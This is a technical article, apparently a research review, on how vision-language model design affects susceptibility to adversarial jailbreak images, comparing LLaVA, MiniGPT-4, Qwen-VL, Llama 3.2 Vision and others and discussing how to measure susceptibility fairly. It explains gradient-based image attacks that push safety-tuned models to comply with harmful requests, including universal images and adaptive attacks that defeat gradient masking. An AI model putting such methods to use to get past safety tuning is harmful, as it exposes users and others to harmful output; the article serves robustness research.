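# How architecture and language backbone affect the susceptibility of vision-language models to adversarial jailbreak images

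## How open vision-language models are built and attacked through images

A vision-language model (VLM) is a neural network that takes images and text as input and writes text. Open VLMs are those whose developers publish the weights, the numbers set during training. Most are assembled from existing parts. A vision encoder turns pixels into feature vectors, a language model writes the answer, and a smaller connector links the two. The language model has usually had safety tuning, which trains it to refuse harmful requests. A jailbreak is an input that makes the model comply anyway.

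An image can jailbreak a VLM. In *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models*, Qi, Henderson and colleagues (2023) altered a photograph of a panda and placed it before harmful instructions. MiniGPT-4, an open VLM that tends to refuse such instructions, then mostly followed them. The attacker uses the model's weights to calculate how to change the pixels, and doesn't need to understand how the model interprets the panda. This calculation is possible because every step between the pixels and the reply is a differentiable function.

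### From pixels to an answer

The first LLaVA, described by Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) in *Visual Instruction Tuning*, is the simplest case, built from two existing networks with very little in between. It takes a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, which is 150,528 numbers at three colour values per pixel. Its encoder is the ViT-L/14 version of CLIP, a network that OpenAI trained to match images with their captions. The encoder cuts the image into 16 rows of 16 squares, each 14 × 14 pixels (the 14 in its name), and computes one feature vector for each of the 256 squares. Its layers mix information between squares, so each vector also contains some information about the squares around it.

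A language model has no direct use for these vectors. It works on embeddings, lists of numbers that stand for words or pieces of words, and CLIP's features have a different length and a different meaning. The connector does the conversion. In LLaVA it is a single trained matrix W, applied to the features Z:

H = W · Z

Each column of H is a visual token, a vector of the same length as a word embedding. The visual tokens and the user's words form one sequence, which the language backbone (here Vicuna, a chat model derived from Meta's LLaMA) processes to predict the reply one token at a time. LLaVA-1.5, described in *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023), keeps this design but replaces the matrix with a two-layer network (a multilayer perceptron, or MLP) and raises the resolution to 336 × 336. *X-LLaVA* (2024) reports that in a version with a larger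 backbone, 576 feature vectors of 1,024 numbers each become 576 visual tokens of 5,120 numbers each.

The connector can turn an image into visual tokens whose embeddings fall between those in the language model's fixed vocabulary. Typed text can only produce embeddings from that vocabulary, so an image can give the model inputs that no typed prompt can. This is a large part of why images work well as attacks.

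Other designs compress the image first. The query transformer, or Q-Former, in *BLIP-2* (2023) has 32 learned queries. Each query uses attention to gather information from all the image features, and the module outputs 32 vectors whatever the image's resolution. *MiniGPT-4* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reuses this encoder and Q-Former unchanged and trains only an added linear layer that matches their output to Vicuna. *InstructBLIP* (Dai, Li and colleagues, 2023) also feeds the user's instruction into the Q-Former, so the same image yields different visual tokens for different questions.

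Llama 3.2 Vision takes in image features through cross-attention layers added to its language model, so it puts no visual tokens into the text sequence. DeepMind's Flamingo used this design earlier. Chameleon is an early-fusion model with no such connector, trained from the start on a single sequence of text and image tokens. Its image tokens are looked up in a fixed codebook, which interrupts ordinary gradients.

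| Model | Vision encoder | Connector | Input resolution (pixels) | Visual tokens | Language backbone | Frozen in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | CLIP ViT-L/14 | linear projector | 224 × 224 | 256 | Vicuna | encoder throughout; backbone in the first stage |
| LLaVA-1.5 | CLIP ViT-L/14, 336-pixel version | two-layer MLP projector | 336 × 336 | 576 | Vicuna v1.5 | as in the first LLaVA |
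| MiniGPT-4 | EVA-CLIP ViT-G/14 | Q-Former from BLIP-2, then one linear layer | 224 × 224 | 32 | Vicuna | everything except the linear layer |
| InstructBLIP | ViT-g/14 | Q-Former that also reads the instruction, then a linear layer | 224 × 224 | 32 | Vicuna or FlanT5 | encoder and backbone |
| Qwen-VL | OpenCLIP ViT-bigG | one cross-attention layer with learned queries | 448 × 448 | 256 | Qwen-7B | backbone in the first stage; encoder in the last |
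| Qwen2-VL | ViT of about 675 million parameters | MLP that merges each 2 × 2 group of features | variable | varies with image size | Qwen2 | backbone in the first stage; encoder in the last |
| Llama 3.2 Vision | ViT-H/14 | cross-attention layers | up to four tiles | none in the text sequence | Llama 3.1 | backbone |
| Chameleon | discrete image tokenizer | none | 512 × 512 | 1,024, discrete | none separate; trained from scratch | image tokenizer, trained beforehand |

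In the table, LLaVA's token count of 256 is calculated from the patch size, and InstructBLIP's count of 32 rests on the assumption that it kept the query count of the BLIP-2 checkpoints it started from. The entries for Qwen2-VL, Llama 3.2 Vision and Chameleon, and for Qwen-VL's encoder, token count and training stages, are commonly cited values and are less certain than the rest.

Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) write in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* that part of MiniGPT-4's Q-Former was fine-tuned, but Zhu and colleagues, who developed the model, kept it frozen. The table follows the developers' description. The two papers that report attacks on "LLaVA" also tested different language models, since Qi and colleagues attacked a version built on Llama 2 Chat and Carlini and colleagues attacked one built on Vicuna.

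The last column of the table helps show what the finished model inherits from its language backbone. LLaVA follows a common two-stage recipe. The first stage trains only the connector, to align image features with word embeddings, and the second trains the connector and backbone together on conversations about images. MiniGPT-4 and InstructBLIP keep Vicuna's weights frozen, so without an image they behave exactly as Vicuna does. Freezing the weights does not protect against the attacks described below, because gradients still pass back through the frozen parts to the pixels.

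### Where refusals come from

Pre-training teaches a language model to predict the next token in a vast body of text, much of it from the internet, so the model can continue harmful text too. It learns to refuse in later training. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (Peláez-González, Herrera-Poyatos et al., 2025) describes the usual sequence. The developer first trains the model on example answers written by people, then on people's preferences between several answers to the same request. When the request is harmful, the preferred answer is a refusal. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses a separate reward model to train on these preferences, while direct preference optimization uses a supervised loss. Language backbones differ considerably in how much of this training they have had. Vicuna was trained on conversations between users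 and ChatGPT, and learned to refuse from ChatGPT's replies, whereas Llama 2 Chat went through instruction tuning and repeated rounds of RLHF that included attempts to provoke harmful answers. In both cases, training makes refusal likely on requests that resemble the training examples but does not remove the model's ability to write harmful text.

Visual training added little to the refusal behavior of early open VLMs. LLaVA's 158,000 visual training samples are conversations, descriptions and reasoning questions about ordinary photographs, and MiniGPT-4's second stage uses about 3,500 image descriptions. These models' refusals therefore come mainly from text-only training.

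### The attack as an optimization problem

Training adjusts the weights so that the model's output fits given data. The attack turns this around: the weights stay fixed and the image changes. The attacker picks texts y₁, …, yₙ that the model ought not to write, each with a request qᵢ, and looks for an image x that makes them probable:

minimize over x in B:  L(x) = − Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | x, qᵢ)

Here p(yᵢ | x, qᵢ) is the probability that the model assigns to the text yᵢ given the image x and the request qᵢ, and B is the set of images the attacker allows. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it, so the negative logarithm turns it into a sum with one term per token. A token adds about 4.6 to the loss if the model gives it a probability of 1 per cent, and about 0.1 if the probability is 90 per cent.

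Published attacks fill in this template differently. Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, use pairs of harmful requests and compliant replies, as in the formula. Carlini and colleagues optimize only for a harmful opening, because a model that begins a reply that way tends to continue it. Qi and colleagues omit the requests and make a small collection of hateful sentences probable given the image alone. They compare this to prompt tuning, in which a developer adapts a frozen language model to a task by optimizing its input. They were surprised that the finished image also elicited help with violent crime, which the collection did not cover.

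The standard way to solve the problem is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Qi and colleagues take from work by Madry and colleagues on image classifiers. The attacker runs the model once and computes the gradient of L with respect to the image. That gives, for each of the 150,528 numbers in a small picture, the direction in which a slight change would lower the loss. The attacker moves every number a little in that direction. If the new image lies outside B, the attacker replaces it with the nearest image inside, which is the projection. Then the cycle starts again. When the budget limits each colour value separately, one step is usually

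xₖ₊₁ = Proj_B ( xₖ − α · sign ∇L(xₖ) )

with α as the step size, and projection is mere clipping. If a value started at 100 on the scale from 0 to 255 and may move by 16, anything above 116 goes back to 116 and anything below 84 goes back to 84.

### Budgets and norms

The set B limits how far the image may depart from a starting image x₀, with distance commonly measured by one of two norms. The maximum norm, ‖x − x₀‖∞ = maxᵢ |xᵢ − x₀,ᵢ|, is the largest change to any single colour value. Under this norm, a budget of ε = 16/255 lets every colour value of every pixel move by up to 16 of the 255 steps. The Euclidean norm, ‖x − x₀‖₂ = √Σᵢ (xᵢ − x₀,ᵢ)², combines all the changes, so a few large changes can use as much of the budget as many tiny ones.

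L∞ and L2 (Euclidean) distances cannot be compared directly. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, changing every value in a 224 × 224 image by ε = 16/255 produces a Euclidean distance of about 24 from the original. Carlini and colleagues report mean distances of 0.86 to 3.91 for successful attacks. If they use the same scale, their images changed far less than a limit of 16/255 would allow.

A bounded attack can change each pixel by at most ε, while an unbounded one can use any valid pixel values. Qi and colleagues tested both on the 13-billion-parameter MiniGPT-4, using 40 harmful instructions in four categories. They sampled ten replies to each instruction and read the replies themselves. With the harmless panda image, the model complied with requests for attacks on social groups in 26.2 per cent of cases. Compliance rose to 61.5 per cent at ε = 16/255, 70.0 at 32/255, 77.7 at 64/255 and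 78.5 without a bound, so most of the increase came at the smallest budget. For violence and crime, the corresponding figures were 50.1, 80.0, 87.3, 81.3 and 84.0, with the peak at 32/255. The drop after that peak may be noise, since each category had few instructions, but the results don't support the idea that a larger budget always makes a stronger image.

Carlini and colleagues set no effective limit on how far the image could change. They began from random noise, stopped once the model produced the target, and then measured how far the image had moved. The success rate was 100 per cent for every model, so only the distance can be used to compare them. This distance measures a different aspect of susceptibility from the success rate of a bounded attack, in which the distance is fixed in advance.

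Whether a perturbation budget matters in practice depends on who supplies the image. Someone jailbreaking a model on their own computer can feed it coloured static and has no reason to hide anything, while someone who plants an image for an unsuspecting user to pass on has more reason to keep it looking normal. Most work on jailbreaks concerns the first kind of attacker, and Qi and colleagues point out that defences can't then rely on the assumption that perturbations are small.

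### Why pixels are easier to optimize than text

A pixel value has 256 levels per colour, close enough to continuous that a small step along the gradient gives another valid image with a slightly lower loss. Repeating this thousands of times can lower the loss much further. In text, the gradient may indicate a direction in which to move a word's embedding, but the nearest point in that direction is almost never a word, so the attacker has to switch to another token, where the gradient's estimate may no longer hold. Images also offer far more possible inputs. Qi and colleagues calculate that a 224 × 224 image can take about 10^362,507 different values, while 32 tokens of text, the number that MiniGPT-4 uses for such an image, allow about 10^128 combinations from a vocabulary of 10,000 words.

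To compare text attacks with image attacks, they replaced the image with 32 optimizable text tokens and minimized the same loss on the same sentences. The text search took about twelve times as much computation and still ended at a higher loss than the image attack with the tightest perturbation budget. On violence and crime, compliance was 24.0 per cent with the optimized text, below the 50.1 per cent with the harmless panda image.

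Carlini and colleagues give good grounds for doubting that safety tuning holds against text attacks. Two text attacks of the time made Vicuna produce toxic output in at most 8 per cent of cases. To find out whether Vicuna was robust or the attacks were weak, they built test problems on GPT-2, a small older model, for which a brute-force search had already found a prompt that worked. Although every problem had a known solution, the better attack solved only 11.1 per cent of them, and 30.6 per cent when it could use ten times as many tokens. They guessed that better text attacks would come, and Zou and colleagues soon published optimized text strings that worked on several commercial chatbots. The advantage of attacking through images is therefore that working inputs are easier to find, which is little evidence about whether a model is safer in one medium than in the other.

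### White-box attacks, transfer and universal images

All of this assumes a white-box attack, in which the attacker has the weights and can compute gradients from the reply back to the pixels. Open models normally allow this. A company that offers its model only through a website withholds the gradients, so an attacker must optimize the image on another model and hope that it transfers, meaning that it also works on a model that wasn't used in the optimization.

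A universal image works for many different requests on the model it was made for, including requests the attacker didn't use while making it. Qi and colleagues' panda image is universal, at least roughly. An image can be universal and still fail to transfer to other models, which is what Schaeffer and colleagues mostly found. They optimized images against a large collection of open VLMs with different encoders and backbones. Every image jailbroke the model or models it was made for, across a range of harmful requests, and a single image could jailbreak eight VLMs at once after about as many gradient steps as one VLM took. The same images had little or no effect on other models, except in a few cases where the models were nearly identical.

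An attacker with the weights and enough time can jailbreak LLaVA, MiniGPT-4, InstructBLIP and dozens of related models, so white-box success alone doesn't distinguish between them. Signs of a difference appear only in how many steps an attack needs or how much it must change the image, and the early evidence is thin and partly contradictory. Schaeffer and colleagues needed a similar number of steps for every model they attacked, whether or not its backbone was safety-tuned. Carlini and colleagues call LLaVA ten times more vulnerable than the other models they tried and attribute the gap to small design decisions. However, their mean distances from the original image were 0.86 for LLaVA, about 2.5 to 2.7 for two versions of MiniGPT-4, and 3.91 for LLaMA Adapter, which feeds image information into the language model through learned prompts. These figures imply a factor of about three for MiniGPT-4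 and four and a half for LLaMA Adapter.

Even the smaller factor would be worth explaining, but the comparison cannot explain it because LLaVA and MiniGPT-4 differ in their encoders, connectors, number of visual tokens, and whether the backbone was retrained or frozen. Any of these differences could make the reply easier or harder to control through the image. If all of these models can eventually be jailbroken, the remaining question is which design choices affect how easily this happens.

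## What it means for one model to be more susceptible than another

Calling LLaVA more susceptible than MiniGPT-4 can mean that attacks on it succeed more often, that an adversarial image changes its behaviour more, that an attacker needs less effort, or that a single image works on more requests. Researchers measure these separately, and a model can do badly on one and well on another.

### Four measures

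The attack success rate is the share of test prompts on which a judge, usually another language model, finds that the attack worked. It is the most direct measure of how dangerous a given image is, but it also counts requests that the model would have answered without the image.

Subtracting a model's baseline rate, its success rate with a harmless image, separates the effect of the attack from the model's existing tendency to give unsafe replies. Rahmatullaev, Druzhinina and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Adversarial Attack on Aligned Multimodal LLMs*, optimized an image separately for each of four VLMs and tested it on SafeBench, a set of harmful queries. Images optimized for a single affirmative phrase raised the rate of unsafe replies from 18.5 per cent without an image to 43.2 per cent on LLaVA-1.5, and from 2.9 to 48.3 per cent on Llama 3.2 Vision. The two models had similar rates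 under attack, but the rise was 24.7 points for LLaVA and 45.4 for Llama.

Rahmatullaev and colleagues' baseline had no image, though, and even a blank one can change how a model responds. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The Uncontrolled Variable*, added a blank white image to harmful requests without changing the wording. The success rate rose from 48 to 81 per cent on Pixtral-12B, an open VLM, and by 39 points on LLaVA-1.5, where Rahmatullaev and colleagues' optimized image had added 24.7. The two experiments used different prompts and judges, so one gain can't be subtracted from the other, but much of LLaVA's 24.7-point gain may have come from the presence of an image rather than its optimization. On Claude Sonnet 4.6, the blank image cut the success rate from 18 per cent to zero. The choice of harmless image matters too. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite refused a set of borderline but harmless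 requests 22 percentage points more often with a black square than with a white one.

A rise in percentage points can also mislead when baselines differ, because a model that already complies half the time can rise by at most 50 points. At the smallest budget that Qi and colleagues tried on MiniGPT-4, compliance rose by 35.3 points for attacks on social groups and 29.9 points for violence and crime. But the share of replies that did not comply fell by about 48 per cent for social groups and 60 per cent for violence and crime, which reverses the order. It's best to print the compliance rates before and after the attack so that readers can do either calculation.

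Effort, measured in distortion or gradient steps, can separate models that all give way in the end. However, an attack finds an image that works, which need not be the closest one. If d* is the smallest distortion that would jailbreak a model and d is the distortion an attack actually produced, then

d ≥ d*

and nothing in the experiment says how large the gap is. A lower d for LLaVA than for MiniGPT-4 could mean that LLaVA has a lower d*, or that the optimizer happened to suit LLaVA better. Step counts have a similar problem, since they depend on the step size and on how many prompts the attacker uses in each step.

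The last measure is success on unseen prompts, which tests whether an image is universal. Forcing one chosen reply to one chosen request mostly shows that the attacker controls the output. *Attention! Your Vision Language Model Could Be Maliciously Manipulated* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that imperceptible changes to an image can steer each token a VLM writes, so attacks of this kind may succeed too often to show which model is more susceptible. An image that also works on new requests has made the model more willing to comply in general. Rahmatullaev and colleagues optimized on 100 harmless and 50 harmful questions and then tested on SafeBench, so their rates measure success on unseen prompts. Such rates still depend on how many training questions the attacker used and how closely they resemble the test questions.

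### Saturation

When an attack's success rate reaches 100 per cent on every model, as it did for Carlini and colleagues, the rate is saturated and cannot show which model is more susceptible.

The common budget of 16/255 may be too large for some comparisons. *VisInject* (Liu and Lao, 2026) cites earlier work by Schlarmann and Hein in which changes of 1/255 were enough to make VLMs write captions chosen by the attacker. Researchers can address this by lowering the budget until the models' success rates differ, and reporting the rates at several budgets. For example, two models might both reach 100 per cent at 16/255, but at 2/255 one might reach 80 per cent and the other 30. Testing only at 16/255 would hide that difference. The models' ranking may also change with the budget, in which case a claim that one is more susceptible has to specify the budget.

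A weak attack that fails on every model can hide differences between models just as well as a strong one that always works. Qwen3-VL-8B gave harmful answers to only 2 per cent of the plain harmful requests that Zhang and colleagues tried, so a blank image could hardly lower the rate any further. When they disguised harmful requests in four different encodings, the success rate without an image rose to between 17 and 63 per cent. Adding the blank image then lowered the rate for three encodings and raised it for the fourth, although only two of the four changes were statistically significant.

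### One set of replies, two rankings

Success rates also depend on what counts as success. In *Seeing the Threat*, Ren, Dras and Naseem (2025) used GPT-4o-mini to sort the replies of several open VLMs into five classes. The table gives their results for AdvBench, a set of harmful requests that they combined with perturbed images.

| Reply (per cent of prompts) | Llama 3.2 Vision | LLaVA-1.5 |
|---|---|---|
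| Hard refusal: declines and gives nothing specific | 37 | 58 |
| Soft refusal: hesitates or gives only general background | 5 | 2 |
| Partial refusal: fulfils part of the request and withholds the rest | 16 | 15 |
| Non-following: misses the request or gives an irrelevant answer | 33 | 6 |
| Non-refusal: tries to fulfil the whole request | 9 | 19 |

Refusals of all kinds add up to 58 per cent for Llama and 75 per cent for LLaVA. Many papers define the success rate as one minus the refusal rate, which gives 42 per cent for Llama and 25 per cent for LLaVA and makes Llama look much worse. If only full compliance counts as success, the figures are 9 and 19 per cent, and Llama looks better. Partial refusals are hard to classify because they contain some of what the user asked for. Adding them to full compliance gives 25 per cent for Llama and 34 per cent for LLaVA, so Llama still looks better,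 but by a smaller ratio.

The reversal occurs because 33 per cent of Llama's replies were non-following. Ren and colleagues found that the model often misread requests as attempts to identify a person and declined them for that reason. Such replies give an attacker nothing useful, so counting them as jailbreaks is wrong. They are also poor evidence that the model recognized the harm, because a model that misunderstands a request might answer it if it were worded more clearly.

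The boundary between refusing and not following is unstable. In *SHIELD*, Ren, Dras and Naseem (2025) tested the same two model families on a sample of 100 AdvBench items, using a different judging prompt and sorting replies into three classes. LLaVA-1.5 had 37 per cent jailbreaks and 2 per cent non-following replies, while Llama 3.2 Vision had 3 per cent and 97 per cent. Counting every non-refusal as a success would give Llama the higher attack success rate, at 100 per cent to LLaVA's 39, whereas counting only jailbreaks makes LLaVA's rate higher. This is the same reversal as before but far larger, and the models seem unlikely to have changed this much between two papers by the same researchers.

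Neither result provides much evidence about white-box susceptibility. The researchers describe the AdvBench images only as gradient-based perturbations and name no source model, perturbation budget or number of steps. If the images were optimized on LLaVA or a close relative, the LLaVA column measures something close to a white-box attack and the Llama column measures transfer. If they came from an unrelated model, both columns measure transfer. The researchers also report no results for the same requests with a harmless image. Ren and colleagues take the low attack success rates against newer models on AdvBench as a sign that better fusion of image and text, and safety tuning after that fusion, now handle perturbation attacks well. They may be right, but images made on some other model would produce the same low rates.

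### Judges, prompt sets and thresholds

Two judges can apply the same definition of success differently. In *MMJ-Bench*, Weng, Xu and colleagues (2025) ran several attacks on six open VLMs and scored every reply twice, once with GPT-4 and once with a classifier from the HarmBench benchmark. One of the attacks, FigStep, writes the harmful request into the picture as text. With GPT-4 as the judge, its success rate was 54 per cent on InstructBLIP and 45 per cent on LLaVA-1.6. With the HarmBench classifier, the rates were 14 and 26.5 per cent, which made LLaVA-1.6 appear the more susceptible model. InstructBLIP was often only repeating the text in the image. Weng and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 counts any harmful description as harmful, while the classifier checks whether the reply answers the request.

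This matters less for perturbed images, which don't contain readable harmful text for the model to repeat. Averaged over the six models, the two judges differed by 3 to 5 points on attacks that optimize pixels and by 17 to 28 points on attacks that draw or write the harmful content. The smaller difference is somewhat reassuring for the comparisons in this field, but it doesn't guarantee that they hold under another judge. Rahmatullaev and colleagues compared Llama Guard, a safety classifier, with a panel of judges on SafeBench's own attack. The attack's success rate on LLaVA was ten times its rate on Phi-3.5 according to the panel (38.4 against 3.8 per cent), but less than twice as high according to Llama Guard (28.9 against 16.1). They also gave Llama Guard only the reply, without the request, so it could miss a short answer that is dangerous only because of the question, such as "yes, that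 is enough".

The choice of prompt set can also change how models rank. In the five-class results of Ren and colleagues, InternVL 2.5 fully complied with 2 per cent of the AdvBench items but 83 per cent of the items in SIUO, a set in which the image and text are each harmless alone but harmful together. LLaVA-1.5 fully complied with 19 per cent of the AdvBench items and 52 per cent of the SIUO items, which were the highest and third-highest rates among the four models. The kind of attack also differed between the two sets, and this explains part of the shift. Some items are also doubtful tests of safety, such as a FigStep question about remedies for high blood pressure, since answering it is hardly a safety failure.

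Some studies instead use a toxicity classifier, which gives each text a score, often from 0 to 1, and count the texts that score above a threshold. The choice of threshold can change which model ranks as more susceptible. For example, half of one model's replies might score 0.6 and 30 per cent of another's 0.9, with all other replies near zero. The first model looks worse at a threshold of 0.5 (50 against 30 per cent), but better at 0.8, where none of its replies are counted.

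Toxicity also differs from compliance. Accurate instructions for a crime may contain no offensive words, and a refusal can be rude. When an attacker optimizes an image to make a model produce insults, success shows that the image controls the tone and content of the text, but not that the model will answer a harmful request. Qi and colleagues optimized an image for hateful sentences and found that it also elicited help with violent crime. The strength of this effect may well differ between models, so a ranking by toxic continuations can't replace a ranking by compliance.

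### Why a failed attack shows little

A successful attack proves that at least one working image exists, but one may also exist when an attack fails to find it. Carlini and colleagues tried text attacks on GPT-2 and found that they missed most of the solutions known to exist, and image attacks can miss solutions in the same way.

Liu and Lao tried to make four VLMs, including BLIP-2, insert a chosen phrase into answers to ordinary questions, with a budget of 16/255. The other three models changed their answers in at least 99 per cent of cases, but BLIP-2's answers didn't change in any of 2,205 cases, even though some of the attacks had used its gradients. This may not be due to its architecture, because the pixels BLIP-2 received weren't the ones optimized on it. A separate network had turned the optimized image into faint noise for an ordinary photograph. Liu and Lao list this step as one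 possible cause, along with BLIP-2's low resolution, its small number of visual tokens, and the possibility that its gradients had too little weight in the joint optimization, but they haven't tested which is right. The attack's objective also matters. Across all four models, the attack disturbed 66.4 per cent of answers, but only 0.756 per cent contained any trace of the attacker's chosen content.

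Qwen-VL's low rates in the tests by Weng and colleagues call for the same caution. On attacks with optimized pixels, it scored between 7 and 13 per cent with either judge, far below LLaVA-1.5. But most of these attacks used images made on MiniGPT-4 models, so the low rates mainly reflect poor transfer from MiniGPT-4 to Qwen-VL. The effect of the budget on LLaVA-1.5 is a sign of this reliance on transfer. Its HarmBench rate fell from 58.5 per cent at a budget of 16 to 51 at 64 and 48.5 without a limit. The best possible white-box attack can't get weaker as the budget grows, because every image allowed at 16 is also allowed at 64, but an image that fits MiniGPT-4 more closely can easily work less well on another model.

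In an adaptive attack, the attacker sees where the first attempt failed and changes the attack to suit the model. If resizing or rounding destroys the perturbation, the attacker includes that step in the optimization. If an operation gives no useful gradient, the attacker replaces it with a smooth approximation for the backward pass. Adaptive attacks are the main check for gradient masking, in which a model looks robust because its gradients are missing or misleading. The attacker can also change the target text. Rahmatullaev and colleagues raised their success rate on Phi-3.5 from 20.5 to 93.4 per cent by optimizing for several affirmative phrases instead of one. If an adaptive attack also fails, that is stronger evidence of robustness, but not proof.

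Some signs of a weak attack are easy to check. If a white-box attack does worse than images transferred from another model, or if its success rate stays low with no limit on how much the pixels can change, the problem is probably the attack rather than the model.

### Conditions of a fair comparison

To attribute a difference to one part of a model, a researcher has to keep the following fixed:

- The budget, in the same pixel units. A change of 0.1 is about 26 of 255 colour steps if pixel values run from 0 to 1, and about 13 if they run from −1 to 1. Euclidean distances also grow with image size, so the same change to every pixel gives a distance 1.5 times as large at 336 × 336 as at 224 × 224.
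- Preprocessing. Shrinking a large image averages neighbouring pixels and can wipe out fine noise, so it matters whether the budget applies before or after resizing. The four models that Rahmatullaev and colleagues attacked each prepare images differently.
- The number of steps, the number of prompts in each step and the number of restarts. It helps to show that the loss has stopped falling, since otherwise a slow optimization looks like a robust model.
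- The objective. Models may split the same target text into different numbers of tokens, so a fixed loss value doesn't mean the same thing for all of them.
- The test prompts, the judge and the rule for replies that neither refuse nor comply. Zhang and colleagues ran the same prompts with and without the image in a single session, because one model's refusal rate without an image drifted between 51 and 54 per cent across sessions.
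- Every component of the model except the one in question, including the training data.

Using the same attack on every model conflicts somewhat with adapting it to each one. Attack settings tuned on LLaVA will favour the attacker on LLaVA and make every other model look safer. A reasonable compromise is to run the same set of attacks on each model, with the same computing budget for tuning them, and compare the attacker's best result on each.

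The last condition on the list is the hardest to meet with public models, which usually differ in several parts at once, as LLaVA and MiniGPT-4 do. Separating the effects of those parts requires either models trained to differ in only one part or enough public models that each difference sometimes occurs without the others.

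## Linear projectors, query transformers and cross-attention layers

LLaVA and MiniGPT-4 differ most visibly in the connector. LLaVA passes hundreds of visual tokens per image to its language model, while MiniGPT-4 passes 32. The evidence is mixed on whether passing fewer tokens makes an attack harder. The distances that Carlini and colleagues measured are consistent with this idea, but other experiments suggest the opposite or are hard to interpret.

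### What each connector does with the image features

A linear projector multiplies each image feature by the same matrix. The two-layer MLP in LLaVA-1.5 also handles every feature separately. If zᵢ is the feature vector for square i of the picture, the corresponding visual token is (omitting constant terms)

hᵢ = W₂ σ(W₁ zᵢ)

where σ is a fixed nonlinear function. With either design each feature gives one token, and the token is longer than the feature. A projector therefore has room to pass on everything that the encoder computed, including the effect of a perturbation.

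The Q-Former in BLIP-2 and MiniGPT-4 has twelve layers, and each of its 32 learned queries consists of 768 numbers. In each layer the queries exchange information with one another through self-attention. In every second layer, each query qⱼ also compares itself with all the image features and takes a weighted average of them:

oⱼ = Σᵢ aⱼᵢ V zᵢ,  with  aⱼᵢ = softmaxᵢ( qⱼᵀ K zᵢ / √d )

Here K and V are learned matrices, d is the length of the compared vectors, and the softmax function makes each query's weights positive and sum to 1. A small feed-forward network then transforms each query's vector. After the last layer, a linear map converts the 32 resulting vectors to the length of word embeddings. In InstructBLIP, the user's instruction enters through self-attention.

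The two designs are also trained differently. *Enhancing Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models via Intermediate Projector* (2025) explains that a Q-Former is pre-trained on image-text pairs before it is connected to a frozen language model. It learns to match images with their captions and to help generate captions, so it may learn to ignore fine noise that no caption mentions. That would not stop a perturbation that makes one image's features resemble another's.

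Qwen-VL uses a simpler query transformer, usually called a resampler. By the commonly cited figures, it has one cross-attention layer with 256 learned queries, and it adds position information to preserve where each feature came from in the image. The resampler reduces the 1,024 features from a 448 × 448 image to 256 tokens.

Later Qwen models have no queries. From Qwen2-VL on, the connector joins the features of four neighbouring squares into one long vector and passes it through an MLP:

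h = MLP([z₁; z₂; z₃; z₄])

This divides the token count by four, but the count still depends on the image's size. A 224 × 224 image gives 64 tokens and a 1,120 × 1,120 image gives 1,600, not counting the markers around them.

With cross-attention layers, the language model's own text positions do the querying. A layer updates the vector t at a text position to

t′ = t + g · Σᵢ aₜᵢ V zᵢ

where g is a learned scaling factor and the weights aₜᵢ come from comparing t with every image feature, as in the Q-Former. Llama 3.2 Vision has such a layer after every fourth self-attention layer, according to Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models*. Every word can therefore read all of the image's features at several depths.

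### The bottleneck argument

The case for query transformers as a protection has three premises:

1. A query transformer passes fewer tokens than a projector.
2. Fewer tokens carry less of the attacker's signal.
3. A model that receives less of the signal is harder to attack.

The claim about token counts holds for the Q-Former but not for query transformers in general. The Q-Former outputs 32 × 768 = 24,576 numbers, while LLaVA-1.5's projector takes in 576 × 1,024 = 589,824, 24 times as many. But Qwen-VL's resampler passes 256 tokens, the same number as the first LLaVA, and Qwen2-VL uses only 64 for a small image, without any queries. The count means little for Llama 3.2 Vision, which has no visual tokens in the sequence and no bottleneck.

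The Q-Former's 32 output tokens may not be few enough to hinder an attacker. A typed prompt of 32 words from a vocabulary of 10,000 contains at most about 425 bits, whereas the Q-Former's outputs, if they are 16-bit numbers, have room for about 393,000. The encoder, the Q-Former and the perturbation budget prevent an image from producing most of the possible outputs, but an attacker needs very little of this capacity. Specifying a ten-token opening from a vocabulary of 32,000 takes about 150 bits, and a compliant model writes the rest of the response by itself. Prompt tuning, to which Qi and colleagues compared their attack, also relies on the capacity of continuous vectors, using a handful of them to adapt a frozen language model.

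The Q-Former's averaging reduces random noise, but it doesn't necessarily reduce adversarial changes. If a query gives equal weight to 256 features and each has an independent random error, the error in the average is 16 times smaller than in a single feature. But a gradient attack optimizes the changes to work together, and if all 256 features shift in the same direction, the average shifts just as far. The weights aⱼᵢ also depend on the image, so the attacker can try to concentrate them on a few features that are easy to control.

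Experiments that drop visual tokens inside a trained model give a rough test of whether fewer tokens help. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Less Is More — Until It Breaks*, asked LLaVA and Qwen2.5-VL whether certain objects were present in a picture. They added random noise of up to 16/255 or 32/255 and kept between 10% and 100% of the visual tokens, choosing those that received the most attention from the text. Noise reduced accuracy more when they kept fewer tokens. Most of this loss disappeared when they forced the model to keep the tokens it would have chosen for the clean picture, so the loss came mainly from noise changing the selection. An attack aimed at the selection did far more damage when the models dropped tokens than when they kept them all.

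In *Visual Token Compression Enhances Robustness of MLLMs*, Gu, Cui and colleagues (2026) dropped the visual tokens that the text attended to least, at chosen layers in the middle of the language model. This raised Qwen2.5-VL's average refusal rate on three sets of jailbreak images from 20.4 to 33.7 per cent. Four other ways of reducing tokens left that average between 19.8 and 22.7 per cent, and on SafeBench, one of the three sets, all four lowered the refusal rate from 19 per cent to between 0 and 16. Dropping the tokens best aligned with the text also made the model refuse much less. The effect of having fewer tokens therefore depends heavily on which ones remain. *Still There, No Longer Seen* (2026) lists both attacks that exploit token compression and defences built on it.

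Neither experiment is conclusive for a Q-Former. Both removed tokens from models that had learned to use all of them, whereas a Q-Former learns from the start to put the information it needs into 32 tokens. The jailbreak images that Gu and colleagues used mostly show harmful content as text or drawings, and the noise in the experiment on object questions was random. The results are still evidence against a general rule that fewer tokens make a model safer.

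The last premise links the amount of signal to the difficulty of the attack, and the link is weak because a network can amplify what it receives. For a small change δ to the image x, the loss changes by roughly ∇L(x) · δ. To lower it by an amount Δ, the attacker therefore needs a Euclidean distance of about

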